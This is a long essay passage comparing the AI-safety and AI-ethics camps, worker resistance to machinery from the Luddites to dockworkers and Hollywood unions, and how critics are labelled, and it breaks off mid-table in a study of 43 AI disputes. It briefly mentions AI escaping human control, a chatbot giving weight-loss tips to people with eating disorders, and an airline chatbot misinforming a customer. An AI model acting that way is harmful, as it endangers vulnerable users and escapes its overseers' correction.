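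Lifland complains that the measures would achieve too little. He and his colleagues estimate that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They are more enthusiastic about waiting periods. If Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress, they would expect full automation of AI research to arrive about two weeks later. These figures come from a model with wide uncertainty, but they explain why many people in AI safety were unimpressed by a step that looked drastic in the headlines.

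### A third position

Kapoor and colleagues think both camps leave something out. They sort responses to AI by whether people take seriously its potential to transform society, and whether they take seriously the obstacles that slow its effects, such as regulation and organisational habits. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, which they expect superintelligence to overcome. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some of the industry's strongest critics share this belief and so concentrate on slowing the technology down.

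Some people understand the obstacles to AI deployment well but treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and try to limit AI wherever it would disrupt them. Kapoor and colleagues instead want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, with alignment as only one of many defences. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will determine most of its effects.

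Kapoor and colleagues use drug development as an example. An enthusiast predicts that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds the drugs. They agree with the sceptic but think the next step is to ask whether trials could be faster without becoming less safe.

They are also more cautious than many safety researchers about AI that improves itself. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and they take self-improvement seriously enough to want early warning of it.

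Their account is less fair to people who object to deployments. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as an example of protecting the status quo for its own sake. That criticism works against someone who opposes the cars because of crashes, but a taxi driver who expects to lose his income can accept every safety statistic and still object. He may have no good claim to the job, but he might reasonably ask for compensation, and a society trying to adapt to AI needs to know that he will ask for it.

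### Where the camps really differ

Bristow and colleagues think the deepest disagreement may be about probability. People in alignment generally believe that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous systems that nobody can control. People in AI ethics tend to think this is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, or impossible. Many of their other disagreements follow from this one. For example, people who put the chance of extinction near zero will almost inevitably see the subject as a distraction, which is hard to do if you put the chance at 10%. Evidence could in principle narrow this gap, and incidents such as the one at OpenAI have probably begun to do so.

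The two camps would still disagree about priorities even if they agreed on the size of the risks. Safety-focused researchers tend to weigh everyone's interests equally and add them up, so a small reduction in a risk to billions of people can outweigh a large harm to a few thousand. Ethics-focused researchers more often give priority to people who are already badly off. They would hesitate to tell the claimants who lost their rent money that another problem took priority because addressing it had a greater total benefit.

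The two sides also differ over whether anyone should build very general AI even if it is safe. Häggström reports Torres's suspicion that safety researchers who now want to slow down will join the race once they think they have solved alignment. He finds the suspicion unhelpful, but it is partly accurate. Lifland's objection is conditional, since he wants to prevent dangerous AI only until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently colonial project, so proof that it was safe would not remove that objection.

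The last difference is over what would count as solving the problem, which *Mind the Gap!* describes as a contrast between control and justice. Suppose alignment researchers succeed completely, and the benefits office replaces its old program with a model that does exactly what its managers intend, which is to stop payments first and hear appeals later. A safety researcher could inspect the model and find nothing wrong with it, but the claimants would still be unable to pay their rent.

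## What workers who fought machines demanded and what followed

Workers objected to particular uses of machines long before AI, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts. In June 1786, thousands of Yorkshire cloth workers petitioned against scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning. *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers, 1786* (2017) reprints their petition from the Leeds Intelligencer. The petitioners calculated that a machine running day and night did the work of 20 men and needed 8 to tend it, so it put 12 men out of work. They supposed there were about 340 machines around Leeds, which meant some 4,000 men had lost their jobs. When people advised them to learn another trade, they replied that another machine might take that work too before they had finished a second apprenticeship.

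The petitioners' calculation works only if people go on buying the same amount of cloth. Machines made cloth cheaper, so people bought more of it, and the growing industry hired people for other tasks. The petitioners could count the 12 men who lost their places at each machine, but not the jobs that cheaper cloth would create, many of them for other people in other towns. Over the next half-century, workers were often right about how a machine would affect their own trade but wrong about the effect of machines on employment in general.

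### The Luddites

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, the attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811, spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812, and later reached Leicestershire and Derbyshire. The Luddites also petitioned, protested in public and wrote to officials and factory owners.

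The workers' targets varied by region. Nottinghamshire knitters made stockings on hand-powered frames, a type of machine already more than 200 years old, and did not object to the frames themselves. They objected when hosiers, the merchants who employed them, cut their rates or hired people who had not served an apprenticeship. They also objected to "cut-ups", cheap stockings sewn together from pieces of a wide knitted sheet. Cut-ups fell apart easily, and the knitters thought they were ruining the market for good stockings. In December 1811, a newspaper reported that frame-breakers had entered a house with six frames and smashed four, but spared the other two because their owners had not lowered wages.

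The croppers of Yorkshire objected to the shearing frame itself. They were well-paid craftsmen who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, and the frame did the same job with much less skill. They also opposed the gig mill, which raised the nap of the cloth before shearing. A statute of 1551 prohibited gig mills, and the croppers spent heavily on lawyers to get it enforced. The violence came after Parliament had suspended the old woollen laws in 1803 and repealed them in 1809.

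In 1812, during the croppers' dispute, someone writing on behalf of Ned Ludd told a Mr Smith, who owned shearing frames near Huddersfield, to take them down or have them destroyed. The writer's men would not lay down their arms until the House of Commons repealed the law that punished frame-breaking with hanging and passed "an Act to put down all Machinery hurtful to Commonality", a phrase often quoted as the Luddites' creed.

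The phrase could mean that all machinery hurts the common people, or that Parliament should put down only the machinery that hurts them. The second reading seems more likely, because the letter was about shearing frames and the croppers worked in an industry full of other machines. If so, the writer named a target, gave a reason that would apply to similar cases, and made a demand. But the writer did not explain who would decide which machines were hurtful, and Mr Smith had little reason to expect a neutral judge.

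The knitters made more precise demands. Their organiser, Gravener Henson, took a bill to Parliament in 1812 that would have made hosiers mark stockings by quality, restricted some cheap production methods and outlawed payment in goods instead of money. It would have let hosiers keep their frames. The Commons removed much of the bill and passed the rest in July, but the Lords rejected it. Opponents argued that Parliament had no business interfering between masters and workmen.

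Parliament had been much quicker to protect the frames. In March 1812 it made frame-breaking a capital crime, despite Lord Byron's opposition in his first speech in the Lords. It replaced death with transportation in 1814 and restored the death penalty in 1817, after a new wave of attacks that included the destruction of more than 50 lace machines at Loughborough. In January 1813, the authorities in York hanged 17 men for crimes that included a murder, robberies and an attack on a mill.

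The Luddites' opponents described them in different ways. The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* reproduces a handbill that an anonymous writer in Manchester addressed to "Fellow Weavers" in March 1812. The writer called the attacks "wicked outrages" but also tried to reason with the people involved, asking one trade after another whether machinery had injured it. Colliers, the writer argued, sold the coal that steam engines burned, and the engines ate no food. This was good economics, but a collier's extra wages did not help a weaver. Earl Fitzwilliam, who represented the Crown in the West Riding of Yorkshire, was concerned mainly with order. In his *Report of Luddite activity in Yorkshire, 1812*, he told the home secretary that there were certainly "combinations for mischievous purposes", but that the state of the area was less alarming than people supposed.

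### What historians make of them

Eric Hobsbawm argued in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that many of these attacks were "collective bargaining by riot". Trade unions were illegal until 1824 and knitters worked in scattered cottages, so strikes were hard to organise, but threatening an employer's property could serve the same purpose. This explains why a Nottinghamshire knitter might smash one frame and spare another of the same design.

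In *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), E. P. Thompson argued that the Luddites were defending a customary system of apprenticeship, fair prices and decent work, which Parliament was dismantling without replacing it. In a passage quoted by the historian Randall, Thompson suggested that lost causes like theirs may offer insights into "social evils which we have yet to cure". Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* similarly concludes that the protests of 1811 to 1830 tended to challenge how machinery affected labour and society, rather than innovation itself. This fits the knitters well but the croppers less well, since the croppers would have welcomed the end of the shearing frame.

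The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *The Lever of Riches* (1990) that resistance by threatened groups is one of the forces that have stopped technical progress in many societies, and that Britain industrialised partly because its government suppressed such resistance. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), he, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth point out that the permanent mass unemployment people feared in the nineteenth century did not arrive, though they accept that many displaced workers suffered in the meantime.

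Thompson and Mokyr disagree less than they seem to, because Thompson asked what happened to the croppers and Mokyr asked what happened to Britain. A cropper could have been right that the shearing frame would ruin him, even though his grandchildren were better off because of it. But Mokyr's argument shows that if Parliament had let every threatened trade block new machines, it would have protected thousands of skilled men while keeping decent coats from millions of people who had never owned one.

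### The Swing riots

The next great wave of machine-breaking came from farm labourers who had lost work to threshing machines. They had threshed grain by hand through the winter, when there was little other work. Conversable Economist's *The Captain Swing Riots* (2019) puts the number of riots between the summers of 1830 and 1832 at 3,000 and describes them as the largest case of popular unrest in England since 1700. Labourers burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who ran poor relief and sent threatening letters signed by the mythical Captain Swing. Most of all, they destroyed threshing machines, and they usually wanted higher wages as well.

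Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. Places with more machines had more riots, but this alone proves little, because farmers might have bought machines where labour relations were already bad, or avoided buying them where they expected trouble. So they used each parish's share of heavy soil as an instrument, meaning something that affects how many machines farmers bought but should not otherwise affect whether labourers rioted. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop for which the early machines paid best. Caprettini and Voth found that parishes whose soil favoured the machines had more riots, and concluded that the machines were an important cause.

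The method works only if soil affected unrest solely through the machines, and it may have had other effects. Wheat-growing parishes also had more seasonal work and perhaps more people on poor relief. Aidt and Leon (2018), in *Structural factors or contagion?*, found that the type of agriculture in a parish and its people's capacity to organise both mattered. They also examined contagion, the spread of riots from one parish to the next. Where it occurred, a second riot might reflect news of the first rather than a shared grievance. These problems don't rule out the machines as a cause, but they make it uncertain how much of the unrest the machines caused.

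Caprettini and Voth also found that rioting was less common where labourers could get other work, and that the machines increased rioting more where the enclosure of common land had already impoverished people. The machines did the same work in all these parishes, but labourers who lost their winter's work differed in whether they had anything else to live on. The pattern fits people who objected to the terms on which farmers used the machines, not people who simply hated machinery.

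The government tried nearly 2,000 people, executed 19 and transported almost 500 to Australia. But some local authorities had sympathised. In November 1830, magistrates in Norfolk publicly recommended that farmers stop using threshing machines, and the new home secretary, Lord Melbourne, had to tell magistrates not to give way.

In many places, the labourers still got what they wanted. Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines did not return on the old scale for many years, and that the labourers' machine-breaking was the most effective of the century. One reason may be that farmers had less to lose from giving up machines than mill owners did. In a parish with too many labourers, a farmer who used a machine to save on winter wages paid much of the money back through the local tax that supported the unemployed.

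### How the forecasts turned out

The croppers lost their trade about as quickly as they had feared. According to their petition to Parliament, which Thompson cites, the number of machine-driven shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to 1,462 in 1817. Of 3,378 croppers in 1817, 1,170 had no work and 1,445 had only some, leaving fewer than one in four fully employed. The croppers compiled these figures themselves and had good reason to exaggerate the losses, but nobody disputes that the trade soon disappeared.

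Handloom weavers in the cotton industry took longer to lose their trade. Their number fell from more than 200,000 in the 1820s to about 40,000 by 1850, and their pay collapsed well before most of them left.

The knitters' trade survived. The number of stocking frames grew from about 30,000 in 1812 to about 48,000 in 1844, and steam-powered knitting became common only later. The knitters had predicted that cheap methods and untrained labour would make them poor, and they did become poor. But no bill could have prevented some of their bad luck, such as the fashion for trousers, which hid men's stockings and reduced the demand for fine ones.

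Wages across the economy also gave workers reason to complain. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 37% between 1800 and 1840, while real wages (what people's pay could buy) stagnated. Machinery did eventually raise wages, but a cropper aged 25 in 1812 would have been 53 by 1840, near the end of his working life.

The more general fear, that machines would leave a large part of the population permanently without work, was wrong. Great Britain's population grew from about 10.5 million in 1801 to about 21 million in 1851, and most of the additional people found work. Unemployment rose sharply in bad years but fell again when trade recovered.

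Economic historians still disagree about how long wages stagnated and why. Charles Feinstein calculated that the average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s, while Gregory Clark finds much faster gains from the 1820s. Much of the difference comes from how they measure the prices of food and rent. Even if Allen is right about the stagnation, machines were not the only possible cause. The population was growing quickly, Britain was at war with France until 1815, and several harvests failed. The croppers' case is easier to judge because the shearing frame did the same job they had been doing.

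An official in 1812 could therefore have learned something from the croppers about the future of cropping but rather little about the future of employment, probably because they knew their own workshops very well but understood the national economy no better than anyone else.

### The docks

For years the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), which represented American dockworkers on the Pacific coast, had used work rules to keep jobs. Some rules limited how much cargo a crane could lift in one sling, and others required gangs of a certain size or made workers handle the same goods more than once. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) revised these rules so that employers could work more efficiently, and set up a fund for the workers in return.

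Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* describes the bargain in the parties' own terms. Employers would be free of restrictions on labour-saving devices and of "unnecessary men", and workers would be protected against the machines' effect on their jobs. The employers agreed to pay $29 million over about five and a half years to support early retirement and guaranteed minimum weekly earnings. They also promised not to lay off fully registered men because of mechanisation.

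Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the union, reviewed the results in 1979. In a passage quoted by Air Freight News, he wrote that membership had declined but "no one has been laid off", and that earnings had risen. He thought dockworkers had accepted the machines partly because they made the work easier. Fairley was not neutral, since he had helped run the union that made the deal, but a union official would normally have little reason to hide layoffs.

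His verdict is compatible with a large loss of jobs, because a port can shrink its workforce without dismissing anyone by not replacing older workers who retire. The people who lose are then those who would have become dockworkers in 1970. They had no vote in 1960 and probably never knew what they had lost through the agreement. The promise against layoffs also did little for casual workers, who were not fully registered.

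The bargain did not satisfy the members for long either. In 1971 they began a strike that lasted more than four months. They wanted, among other things, a guarantee of a full week's work or pay, no further cuts in the size of gangs, and more of the work of packing and unpacking containers. The shipping container had spread much faster than most people expected in 1960. Fairley blamed the dockworkers' setback more on unexpected developments like this than on the design of the plan.

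In 2008 the ILWU made a similar trade and let employers automate whole terminals in return for other benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. But the association represents the employers, and operators may have automated their terminals because they expected more cargo. The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), claimed in a video described by S&P Global that automation in Los Angeles and Long Beach had eliminated some 600 jobs. The shipping company Maersk responded with figures showing that the number of dockworkers there had grown. Both could be right, since a busier port may employ more people than before but 600 fewer than it would have without the machines.

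The West Coast's experience led the ILA to oppose even partial automation. When its members went on strike in October 2024, its president, Harold Daggett, demanded "absolute airtight language that there will be no automation or semi-automation". The ILA also wanted a rise of $5 an hour in each of six years. According to gCaptain's *Why the ILA Union Is Battling Against Port Automation*, the existing contract already banned fully automated equipment but let employers install semi-automated equipment if the union agreed. The new demand would have banned semi-automated equipment too, preventing employers from adding cranes like those already used in Virginia and New Jersey, which move containers part of the way by themselves.

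Employers thought this was unaffordable. The Journal of Commerce (2024) reported that shipping lines had long complained of high labour costs and low productivity at American ports, and predicted that they would resist giving up the automation rights in their earlier contracts. The strike ended after three days with an agreement on wages but not on machines. Talks collapsed in November when, according to the ILA (2024), management announced plans for semi-automation after promising not to introduce it. Donald Trump, then president-elect, publicly supported the union in December, and the two sides settled in January 2025.

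The ILA won $24 of the $30 hourly raise that Daggett had demanded, which will take top pay from $39 to $63 an hour (Fortune, 2025). It did not get the ban on semi-automation. The contract, published by the employers' association USMX, prohibits equipment that is "devoid of human interaction" and also prohibits remote control of the large cranes that unload ships. It allows terminals to add semi-automated cranes in their storage yards on certain terms. A union member must control, in person or remotely, how each new crane moves cargo to and from ships and trucks. When a terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, it needs at least one operator per crane.

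The contract also sets a procedure for other new technology. An employer must give notice, and the local union then has 120 days to negotiate over staffing. If they can't agree, a joint committee gets 30 days, and after that an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The union can therefore delay a machine for perhaps seven months, plus the time arbitration takes, but can't veto it. It can demand an audit to check whether the technology works as the employer promised. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

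Early accounts made the deal sound slightly better for workers than the published contract. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* reported in January that employers would add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in place, but the published contract keeps current staffing for existing rail-mounted cranes. Dennis Daggett, the union's vice-president, told delegates that new technology would not reduce staffing or hours, according to FreightWaves' *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*. The contract's article on technology requires a staffing settlement before a machine arrives, but does not promise as plainly that staffing won't fall.

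Nearly 99% of voting ILA members approved the contract (Supply Chain Dive, 2025). It is too soon to judge the union's forecast that semi-automation will destroy jobs. Virginia's port planned to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already had, so there should be evidence before the contract expires in September 2030.

### Film and television

Hollywood writers made AI an issue before most studios had firm plans for it. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) began a 148-day strike in May 2023, mostly over pay, staffing and income from streaming. The guild also wanted strict limits on AI, but the studios rejected these and offered an annual meeting to discuss advances in technology. In September, the WGA (2023) published its demands alongside the settlement, and three years later it summarised the changes in a new contract.

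| Issue | Demand in May 2023 | Settlement in September 2023 | Added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a writer | AI can't write or rewrite scripts | AI is not a writer; companies can't make writers use it, but writers may choose to if the company agrees | Nothing |
| AI text as a starting point | It can't be source material | It does not count as source material, and companies must tell writers when they hand it over | Nothing |
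| Training AI on scripts | Prohibited | The guild keeps its right to argue that this is unlawful or breaks the contract | Notice when a company licenses scripts for training, and a discussion if the guild asks |

Under the settlement, a studio can still generate a script with a chatbot, but the script is much less useful for cutting writers' pay. Writers generally earn less, and may have to share credit, when they adapt existing material. Without the settlement, a studio could have generated a poor draft in a minute, called it source material and hired a writer to "adapt" it. The guild identified the specific way the technology would hurt its members and blocked it, which was probably worth more to them than a general statement against AI.

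The guild won very little on AI training in 2023 and only slightly more in 2026. TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP* reports that the studios refused to set a payment for training licences because none of them was about to sign one. Disney's partnership with OpenAI had ended when OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator. The guild's more urgent problem was its health plan, whose reserves had fallen by $122 million in two years. The studios offered record contributions to the plan, and in return, as WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* explains, the guild accepted a contract of four years instead of the usual three. The guild will therefore wait a year longer than usual to renegotiate the AI terms.

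Actors negotiated more detailed protections in 2026. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, distinguishes digital replicas (computer-generated copies of real performers) from synthetics (artificial performers not recognisable as any real person). The best-known synthetic is Tilly Norwood, whose creators presented her as an AI actress. Observers expected the union to demand that any production using a synthetic pay what a human actor would have earned into a fund. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, two studio sources called this "Tilly tax" a nonstarter because studios were not yet using synthetics.

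The studios instead accepted a test, declaring that they don't intend to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), the producer must show this value in comparison with both an ordinary performance and a digital replica. The second comparison is demanding because a replica can do most of what a synthetic can, but requires a real actor who consents and is paid. If a producer breaks the rules, the union can seek damages greater than the wage a human would have earned.

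Nobody defined "significant additional value", so an arbitrator will have to decide what it means. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty will deter producers. He may be right while synthetics are a novelty, but one ruling in producers' favor could make them much more attractive. Other changes are firmer. For productions that begin filming from July 2027, producers will need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub the performance into another language. The old contract didn't require consent for this. Producers also can't use a replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work.

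Dalton (2026) reported in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* that more than 90% of the votes favoured the actors' contract, but only about 19% of eligible members voted. The Directors Guild approved its own four-year deal three weeks later. Ray (2026) describes that deal as an attempt to protect members' jobs in *DGA Ratifies New 4-Year Deal Aimed at Protecting Jobs Amid Industry Slump*.

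The slump makes it hard to check the unions' predictions. Writers have had less work since 2023, which is what many of them feared AI would cause, but studios have also approved fewer projects, which would reduce writers' work even without AI. To find out what AI contributed, researchers would need to compare similar productions that did and did not use it. The contract terms may also have prevented some of the harm the writers predicted, in which case its absence would be weak evidence that they were alarmist.

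### Whether conditions fared better than bans

A union leader might hope to learn from these disputes whether it is wiser to demand a ban or conditions. The table compares what workers asked for, what they got, and what they could do to the other side if it refused.

| Demand | Type | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croppers: no gig mills or shearing frames | Ban | Lawsuits, then violence | Failed |
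| Knitters' bill of 1812 | Conditions | Petitions, alongside frame-breaking | Failed |
| Swing: no threshing machines | Ban | Arson and machine-breaking | Succeeded in many places for years |
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Conditions | Control of work rules and the power to strike | Succeeded |
| East Coast docks: no semi-automation | Ban | Three-day strike and the threat of another | Conditions instead |
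| Writers: no AI scripts | Ban | 148-day strike | Conditions instead |
| Writers: no training on scripts | Ban | The same strike | Left open |
| Actors: a fee for each synthetic | Conditions | Possible strike | A different condition |

Workers who asked for conditions on the use of machines did not clearly do better than those who opposed the machines outright. The knitters asked for moderate regulation and got nothing, while the Swing rioters demanded the removal of the machines and often succeeded. The studios rejected the actors' proposed fee even though it would have let them use as many synthetic performers as they could pay for. Leverage seems to explain the results better. Dockworkers can stop a large part of a country's trade within hours, whereas the knitters could not legally strike or vote.

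Demands for bans and demands for conditions are also hard to tell apart, because a negotiator may demand a ban to win conditions. Daggett probably knew that employers would not scrap plans for cranes they had spent years preparing. If he had first asked for one operator per crane, he might have ended up with one for every two. Anyone who counts only the final terms will conclude that demanding conditions works, because most successful negotiations over machines end in conditions, even if they began with a demand for a ban.

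Eight demands would be too few to show whether conditional demands succeed more often than bans, even if the results were clearer. Suppose three of four conditional demands had succeeded and only one of four bans. If the type of demand made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least that favourable to conditions about 24% of the time. The demands are also not independent, because two come from the same strike and the East Coast union was reacting to what had happened in the West. They also come from famous disputes, while most disagreements about a new machine in a workshop end without anyone writing about them.

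The ILA demanded no automation or semi-automation, in "absolute airtight language". Four months later its members voted almost unanimously for a contract that allows more semi-automated cranes, so a demand that sounds categorical can still be negotiable. An employer who had taken the demand literally would have thought there was nothing to discuss, and would have missed the terms on staffing levels, audits and pay that the dockworkers were willing to accept.

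The contracts for writers, actors and East Coast dockworkers all expire between May and September 2030. Their unions will then have to decide what to ask for, with several years of evidence about how the machines have affected their members' work.

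## How critics are labelled and how institutions answer them

Someone who labels a critic describes the person without answering the objection. Suppose a parent tells a school board that its new tutoring software marks some correct fractions as wrong, and a board member replies that certain parents have never liked computers. That may well be true of this parent, but the board still doesn't know whether the software marks fractions correctly, which a teacher could check in ten minutes.

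The label "Luddite" can be fair, since some people do resist all AI deployment. But people rarely check a critic's record before applying it.

### From "Luddite" to "doomer"

MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) observed that by the 1990s Americans often began even mild criticism of a technology with "I'm no Luddite, but". Newspapers had started to write about a movement of "neo-Luddites", which included the novelist Wendell Berry and the film-maker Godfrey Reggio. They preferred some technologies to others, such as renewable energy to oil and coal. Berry wrote lovingly about farm tools, and Reggio used the latest film equipment to show the dangers of global industry. The historical Luddites were selective too, so the insult was unfair to both groups.

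MIT Technology Review argued that such labels keep dissenters out of policy debates. Its example was a panel on computers in schools that an advisory council to President Clinton had recently assembled. Nearly all the panellists were known enthusiasts, and the council did not invite prominent sceptics such as Neil Postman and Larry Cuban. Reports of the discussions then stressed the panel's unanimity. The example shows that the council left out people who disagreed, but not that the word "Luddite" was the reason. The magazine itself used the label "zealots" for anyone who would call Berry anti-technology.

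In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who warned of an AI catastrophe, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. Musk ran an electric-car company and a rocket company, and had helped found OpenAI the month before. Some critics of the industry have since proudly adopted the name. The journalist Brian Merchant, for example, presented the Luddites as forerunners of today's workers in *Blood in the Machine* (2023).

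"Doomer" is a more recent label for people who think AI might wipe out humanity. It was already slang for those who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. The word suggests someone who has given up hope, but most people called doomers have not. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%, which means humanity will probably survive. Someone certain of disaster would also have little reason to campaign for a pause.

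People also accuse AI developers of spreading doom. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a 6,500-word essay on the benefits of AI, in which he expressed surprise that so many developers' public statements were "so filled with doom". Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, reads this as a jab at Anthropic's Dario Amodei. If so, Zuckerberg was making the accusation against a competitor who sells much the same product.

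Wilkins also complains that executives treat public anger as a trust problem that better messages could solve. This is a gentler way of answering the person instead of the objection. If a resident expects a data centre to raise her electricity bill, an essay on abundance doesn't address her concern. But calling the executives "clueless" labels them too. They may understand the complaints perfectly and find it cheaper to change the message than the product.

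### Newton's two camps

The technology journalist Casey Newton published the best-known attempt to sort AI's critics, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, in Platformer in December 2024. He had just attended a Berkeley conference for engineers, safety researchers, academics and others. He divided critics into a camp that thinks AI "is fake and sucks" and a camp that thinks it is "real and dangerous". He associated the first with outsiders who post on social networks and in newsletters, and the second with people who build or study AI. He placed himself in the second.

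Newton also set out the first camp's argument: language models only predict text and don't understand it, so they can't become superintelligent; making them larger has begun to bring smaller gains; these limits are permanent; and the industry will therefore never recover its investment. In reply, he pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to practical uses such as detecting tuberculosis from a patient's voice. He thought the sceptics were "hyper-fixated" on trivial failures, like miscounting the letters in "strawberry", and so overlooked growing dangers. Amazon's security chief, for example, had reported that attempted attacks on its systems had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months, and partly blamed generative AI.

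Newton's main example was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had said that generative AI would "soon flame out". Marcus had published prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, but by 2023 GPT-4 answered them all correctly. Newton put this to Marcus and printed his reply that developers train new models on the published examples, so the models pass those but still fail on slight variations.

Developments since 2024 have supported Newton's view of AI capability. Models have improved enormously, and generative AI has not collapsed. Anyone reassured by the belief that it soon would collapse has had two years less to prepare.

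Casey Newton's two camps have held up less well. He conceded that Gary Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", so the only critic he discussed at length did not hold the view that defined the camp. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called the division a false dichotomy and added that sceptics tend to document AI's risks, not deny them. In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, the political scientist David Karpf took a position that fits neither camp, arguing that AI is real but "the hype is manufactured".

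Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI and education, gave the most useful reply. In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* (2024), he sorted sceptics into many smaller groups and asked of one group after another whether its members think AI is fake or that it sucks. Cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell doubt that larger language models will be enough to reach human-level intelligence, but many of them expect progress by other routes. Some linguists describe the limits of language models and also use them to study language. Teachers worry that pupils will let chatbots do their thinking for them, which would be difficult if chatbots didn't work.

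Willison (2024) counted at least nine groups in Riley's scheme and agreed that he belongs among the "technical AI skeptics", who enjoy finding out what the systems can and can't do. People may object less to a label when it accurately describes their views.

Riley and Newton may have had different people in mind. Riley named academics, writers and teachers, while Newton was also thinking of strangers on social media, some of whom do say that AI is a fraud. Neither counted the critics he described, and Riley stressed that he was describing the movement as he saw it, so his groups are an informed insider's impression.

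Distinguishing insiders from outsiders may have done more harm than the two slogans. An engineer at an AI company sees new models months before the public does, so her opinion on their abilities deserves extra weight. But she doesn't see what a benefits office does with a program's output, and she may own shares in her employer.

### Labels in the other direction

Newton's critics also used labels. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* accused him of echoing industry talking points to slander critics. The accusation is an odd one to make against a journalist who agreed with Marcus in the same essay that AI needs a dedicated regulator, and it has no bearing on whether GPT-4 could answer Marcus's prompts. Read's later *The AI backlash backlash* treats the exchange as part of a longer cycle in which hype about AI provoked hostility, which then provoked complaints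 about the critics.

Safety researchers receive labels from two sides. Luccioni and LaCroix, who see a moral panic in much talk about AI, regard warnings of catastrophe as a form of marketing. The investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to develop faster, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that concern about AI risk had "developed into a cult". He divided its advocates into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "bootleggers", who expect to profit from regulation. (The terms come from the American ban on alcohol, which suited both preachers and smugglers.)

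If a safety researcher works for an AI company, her warnings look like advertising, and if she gives up a large salary to campaign, she looks like a cultist, so she can't easily answer both accusations. Neither accusation is evidence of how likely a powerful AI system is to escape human control.

### Forty-three disputes over AI systems

Journalists and investors who argue about critics rarely run the systems in dispute. To study how the institutions responsible for those systems respond, Yulu Pi and five colleagues collected cases for *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit", and got 296 results. They also drew on press coverage and two earlier studies of 40 and 48 cases. After removing duplicates and applying a first filter, they had 87 candidate cases.

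Pi and colleagues included a case only if identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable company or authority and took concrete action to press it. They excluded manifestos, academic criticism and general online discussion. They kept adding cases until new ones added no new kinds of actor, response or outcome, and ended with 43. One researcher coded every case, and two others each checked half. The checkers and the first coder disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and resolved them together.

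The researchers identified four kinds of objector. By their coding, public-interest groups took part in 31 of the 43 disputes, individuals affected by the system in 26, unions and other groups of workers or professionals in 14, and regulators in 12. Most disputes involved more than one kind. Even regulators can struggle to get an answer from a company based abroad.

Thirty of the disputes concerned an institution's practices, such as secrecy or a lack of human oversight, while 15 concerned the system's outputs. Others were about the system's design or the setting in which an institution used it, and one was about a data centre. The objectors often began with a single bad decision and asked how the institution had made it. In the Netherlands, for instance, parents whom the tax authority had wrongly told to repay childcare benefits discovered that its algorithm treated dual nationality as a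 sign of risk.

### Six kinds of response

Pi and colleagues sorted the institutions' responses into six kinds. The table gives one case of each.

| Response | Case | What the institution did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying responsibility | Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares | Argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity | A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him |
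| Denying or playing down harm | A chatbot for people with eating disorders gave weight-loss tips | Accused a user of inventing her complaint | The charity shut the chatbot down |
| Restricting challenges | Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, faced a suit under Illinois privacy law | Argued that the law did not cover a company based in New York | The court rejected the argument |
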